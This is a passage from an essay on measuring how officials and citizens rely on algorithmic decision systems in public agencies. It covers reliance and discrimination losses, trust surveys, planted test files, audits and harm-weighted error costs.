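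An agency therefore can't set a sensible target for overrides or overreliance without knowing how accurate its system is, and it has to revise the target when an update changes that accuracy. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues that researchers often confuse how people rely on AI with how good their decisions are. An agency would make the same mistake if it rewarded A for her 88%, or B for her high d′, without checking how many claimants received the right amount.

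### Where the losses come from

If staff make worse decisions than they could, the agency needs to know whether they follow the system too often or too seldom overall, or follow it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the losses from these two problems by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how likely the person and the system each are to be right in every kind of case.

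Suppose an official and a system disagree on 100 yes-or-no decisions about eligibility. In 60 of them the claimant has had the same job for years, and the system is right 80% of the time. In the other 40 the claimant has just changed jobs, the system's records are out of date, and it is right only 30% of the time. Exactly one of them is right in each case, so the official's first decision is right 20% of the time in the steady-job cases and 70% of the time in the others.

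| Policy | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follow the official's first decision | 40 |
| Always follow the system (baseline) | 60 |
| Follow the system only for steady jobs (ideal) | 76 |
| Follow the system in the best 40 cases | 64 |
| Follow the system in 40 cases regardless of job (what the official does) | 48 |

The ideal decision-maker follows the system in 60 cases, and the official follows it in only 40. If she had picked the best 40, all from people with steady jobs, she would have made 64 right decisions, 12 fewer than the ideal. Those 12 are her reliance loss. She actually made 48. The other 16 are her discrimination loss, which comes from following the system in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the ideal and the baseline, also 16 here, to get a reliance loss of 0.75 and a discrimination loss of 1.

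Eliminating the official's reliance loss would not necessarily gain 12 right decisions, as a manager might expect. Suppose she were told to follow the system in 60 cases instead of 40, but still chose those cases without considering whether the claimant had recently changed jobs. Her reliance loss would disappear, but her discrimination loss would grow from 16 decisions to 24, so she would gain only four right decisions, from 48 to 52. Guo and colleagues accept that an intervention aimed at one loss will probably affect the other. In this example, a warning beside every claimant who has recently changed jobs would help much more than a general instruction to trust the system.

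Guo and colleagues also used their method to reanalyse earlier experiments. In one, participants answered questions from an American law school admission test, and the original researchers suspected that explanations made them rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance far less than following it on the wrong questions did. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would hardly have improved on always following it. Good judgment about when to follow a system has little value in that situation, as official B found with the 90% accurate system.

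A third experiment asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a smaller reliance loss than those who saw the AI's prediction from the start, though their discrimination loss was slightly larger. Researchers who ask for a first decision, as Schemmer and colleagues do, may therefore change the behaviour they want to measure. An agency that tests its staff this way should probably also have them record a first decision in their daily work, or the test results may not apply to that work.

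The ideal decision-maker's performance is hard to estimate from real files because no two are quite alike. With hindsight, an analyst can always say that the ideal decision-maker would have known which file the system got wrong. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit that allows such hindsight and a lower limit that groups similar cases together. Their method also can't distinguish an official who misjudges the system from one who misjudges herself, and these mistakes have different remedies.

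### Whether the public can tell

Most citizens never accept or refuse a system's advice, so researchers have to measure their beliefs instead. They could ask people how often a system is wrong and compare the answers with its measured error rate, as the German survey did for a court tool and a credit score. A much stronger test would cover dozens of systems and measure whether people trust those with higher error rates less.

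Suppose researchers find 40 government systems with known error rates, two from each of 20 agencies, and describe six of them to each respondent without giving the error rate. They could then estimate

trust of person *i* in system *j* = *aᵢ* + *b* × error rate of system *j* + chance variation.

The term *aᵢ* allows for some people trusting every system more than others do. If trust follows reliability, *b* will be negative. The researchers should also add a term for each agency, so that *b* depends only on comparisons between systems in the same agency. If *b* is clearly negative without the agency terms and close to zero with them, people can tell which agencies have more reliable systems, but not which systems within an agency are more reliable.

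The number of systems limits such a study more than the number of respondents. With ten systems, the correlation between error rates and average trust would have to be stronger than about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 40, a correlation of about 0.31 would be enough. Interviewing another 5,000 people about the same ten systems would hardly help. Researchers would now struggle to find even ten government systems with comparable published error rates.

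A trust rating from 0 to 10 can show whether trust moves in the right direction, but not whether it moves by the right amount, because there is no correct trust score for a 10% error rate. Researchers should also ask people to estimate a specific error rate, such as how many of 100 flagged claimants are honest. If people's estimates rose by 20 when the true number rose by 20, the slope of estimates against true numbers would be 1. The average guesses in the German survey imply a slope of about 0.4, but that figure is based on only two tools, which is far too few for it to be reliable.

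If trust is only weakly linked to reliability, asking people both to estimate a system's error rate and to rate their trust in it would also show whether they don't know the error rates or are judging the systems by something else.

Claimants show some of their reliance on the system by whether they appeal. But a fall in appeals may only mean that more wrong decisions are going unchallenged, so the agency has to review a sample of the rejections that nobody appealed. People also have reasons other than trust for not appealing, such as the cost of a lawyer or fear of annoying the office that pays them.

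### Testing officials at work

Researchers have mostly tested these measures on people who are not officials. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 papers used lay people or online crowd workers, and seven used simulated AI. Most of the 22 studied one-off encounters, so they can't show how reliance changes as someone gets used to a system. Agencies could learn more by testing the measures on their own staff.

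The most direct method is to add test files to the normal workload. The agency invents claimants, works out the right answers in advance and attaches wrong advice to some of the files. Because the claimants are fictional, no one loses money when an official makes a mistake. Staff should know that some files are tests, but not which ones. If each of 40 officials received 20 test files, including five with wrong advice, the agency would have 200 chances to see whether officials caught an error. It could estimate the share of errors caught to within about seven percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if some officials are much better than others.

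The test would take each official about four hours if she spent 12 minutes on a file, as the Colorado child welfare teams did. Managers shouldn't use the results in appraisals, because five wrong files are far too few to judge an individual and officials who feared for their jobs would start looking for the test files. Invented claimants may be easy to recognise anyway, particularly in child welfare, where a real family comes with years of records and a worried caller.

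Studying natural faults takes fewer resources and doesn't interrupt anyone's work, as the glitch at the Allegheny hotline showed. An agency can prepare for them by storing the advice each official saw, the data behind it and the version of the software. If someone later finds a fault, researchers can work out what the advice should have been. But faults rarely occur at random, and an agency needs to check whether officials would notice a fault before one happens.

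An agency can also show the advice in a random half of real cases, as the courts did with the Public Safety Assessment. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows how to estimate acceptance from such an experiment without asking anyone for a first decision. For right advice, researchers divide the improvement in accuracy by the largest possible improvement. In the Los Angeles experiment, right suggestions raised caseworkers' accuracy from 38% to 73% on the questions for which some of them saw wrong suggestions. That is 35 points out of a possible 62, so right suggestions changed about 56% of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong.

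Deliberately giving an official wrong advice about a real claimant is harder to defend than withholding advice when nobody knows whether it helps. An agency that is replacing its software can avoid planting errors, because the old and new versions will disagree about some claims and the agency won't yet know which is right. For each of those claims, it could show the official advice from one version, chosen at random, and then investigate all of the claims thoroughly. Officials would then see both right and wrong advice about similar claims.

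An audit that looks only at overrides can be badly misleading, though many agencies would find it the simplest kind to run. With the 90% accurate system, official A refuses 12 figures, nine of which were right, and B refuses 45, 36 of which were right. An auditor would conclude that 75% of A's overrides and 80% of B's were mistakes, and would probably tell both to override less. The audit would miss the seven wrong figures that A accepted. It needs a random sample of accepted advice too, and the auditor should decide each case before learning what the system or the official said.

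Managers also need testing, because they decide whether a system can act without anyone reading its output. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied similar decisions in quiz tournaments, where teams could mute an AI teammate that kept answering wrongly. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and those eight got 79% of the gain that perfect foresight would have brought. But 73% of the mutings came later than the best moment. An agency could similarly compare the date a system's error rate rose with the date somebody switched it off.

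### When the right answer is missing or disputed

All these methods depend on knowing which advice was right. If no later event shows this, the agency has to ask expert reviewers, whose mistakes can distort the results. Suppose a system's advice is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a reviewer misjudges 10% of the right advice and 10% of the wrong advice. Of the 18 pieces of advice she labels wrong, nine will actually be right. Official B, who accepts 60% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice, will then seem to accept 35% of wrong advice. The agency can reduce this problem by having two reviewers judge each case separately and then discuss their disagreements.

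For bail, the missing outcomes are a bigger obstacle than reviewers' mistakes, so researchers have to compare strict and lenient judges, as described earlier. Chatbots have a different problem, because a person may accept half of an answer, ask a follow-up question and then act on something in between. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest planting errors in controlled studies and recording whether people check the sources. They would also look at outcomes, such as whether people achieved their goals. For a benefits chatbot, that could mean checking a month later whether users had claimed the right benefit. Outcomes alone can mislead, since a user may get the right benefit only after a clerk corrects the chatbot's mistake.

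In their October 2026 critique, Benk and Sokol raise a more basic objection to trust calibration. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail, with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly tells her that the left path is shorter. She takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the tool was well calibrated, because its answer was right. But she might have done better to ask which path was safer, wait for the fog to clear or turn back.

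Benk and Sokol argue that relying on advice is only one way of handling uncertainty, and that anyone who measures reliance assumes the system is answering the right question. They also point out that people's goals can change while they use a system, which changes the standard for judging its advice. In their view, Guo and colleagues' method works only when somebody has already settled the options, the goals and the value of each outcome.

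This criticism is strongest for work such as child protection. A score may correctly predict that a county will remove a child from home, while the caseworker needs to know whether help with childcare would make removal unnecessary. High agreement with the score wouldn't show that she had considered this. Benk and Sokol would judge whether she had framed the decision well and chosen a suitable way of making it. That standard is good but hard to score, and they acknowledge that people find it hard to call a choice successful if it ended in injury.

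Their argument has little force where the correct answer can be known, as it can for a face match. Even in child protection, an agency can check the parts of a decision that have correct answers. Nobody may know whether a family needed an investigation, but the agency can establish whether its software used the right records and, if it didn't, whether the worker noticed.

### Giving some errors more weight

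Critics also say that error rates leave out fairness. Counting every mistake equally does leave out a lot, since someone can lose her home over a wrongly stopped payment, while a missed fraud may cost the agency a few hundred pounds. An agency can instead decide how bad each error is and measure reliance by the total harm, because the method of Guo and colleagues works with any score for the outcomes.

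The weights change how much evidence an official should want before she acts. If correct decisions cost nothing, she should uphold a fraud flag only when the chance that it is right exceeds

cost of a false accusation ÷ (cost of a false accusation + cost of a missed fraud).

If stopping an honest claimant's payments is as bad as missing a fraud, she should stop payments only when the probability of fraud is above 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%. The flags in the fraud example are right 16% of the time, so she should refuse to stop payments on nearly all of them unless the file contains strong separate evidence of fraud. A study that ignored how bad each error is might wrongly count those refusals as algorithm aversion.

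The weights can also reverse the ranking of the two officials. With the 90% accurate system, A makes 13 mistakes in 100 cases, seven by accepting wrong figures and six in her own calculations. B makes 23.5 on average, one by accepting a wrong figure and 22.5 in her own calculations. The system's mistakes might usually leave a claimant without money for rent, while the officials' own mistakes usually involve small overpayments. If that makes accepting a wrong figure more than 2.75 times as bad as a miscalculation, B does less harm than A, even though she makes almost twice as many mistakes.

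Researchers can partly account for discrimination by calculating every rate separately for each group. An official might accept 70% of wrong flags overall, but 90% of those against immigrants and 50% of those against everyone else. An agency could add a penalty for such a gap to the total harm. It would then have to decide how much extra error to accept to close the gap, which it can't determine from statistics. It should publish the results for several sets of weights, so people who disagree with its choice can see whether the conclusion depends on it.

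Some objections don't fit into the calculation. If an agency weighed a claimant's right to a hearing against error rates, a sufficiently accurate system would eventually justify abolishing that right. Anyone who regards the hearing as a right has to treat it as a condition that every system must meet before anyone compares error rates. Similarly, measuring how well police officers use face recognition can't settle whether the police should be scanning crowds.
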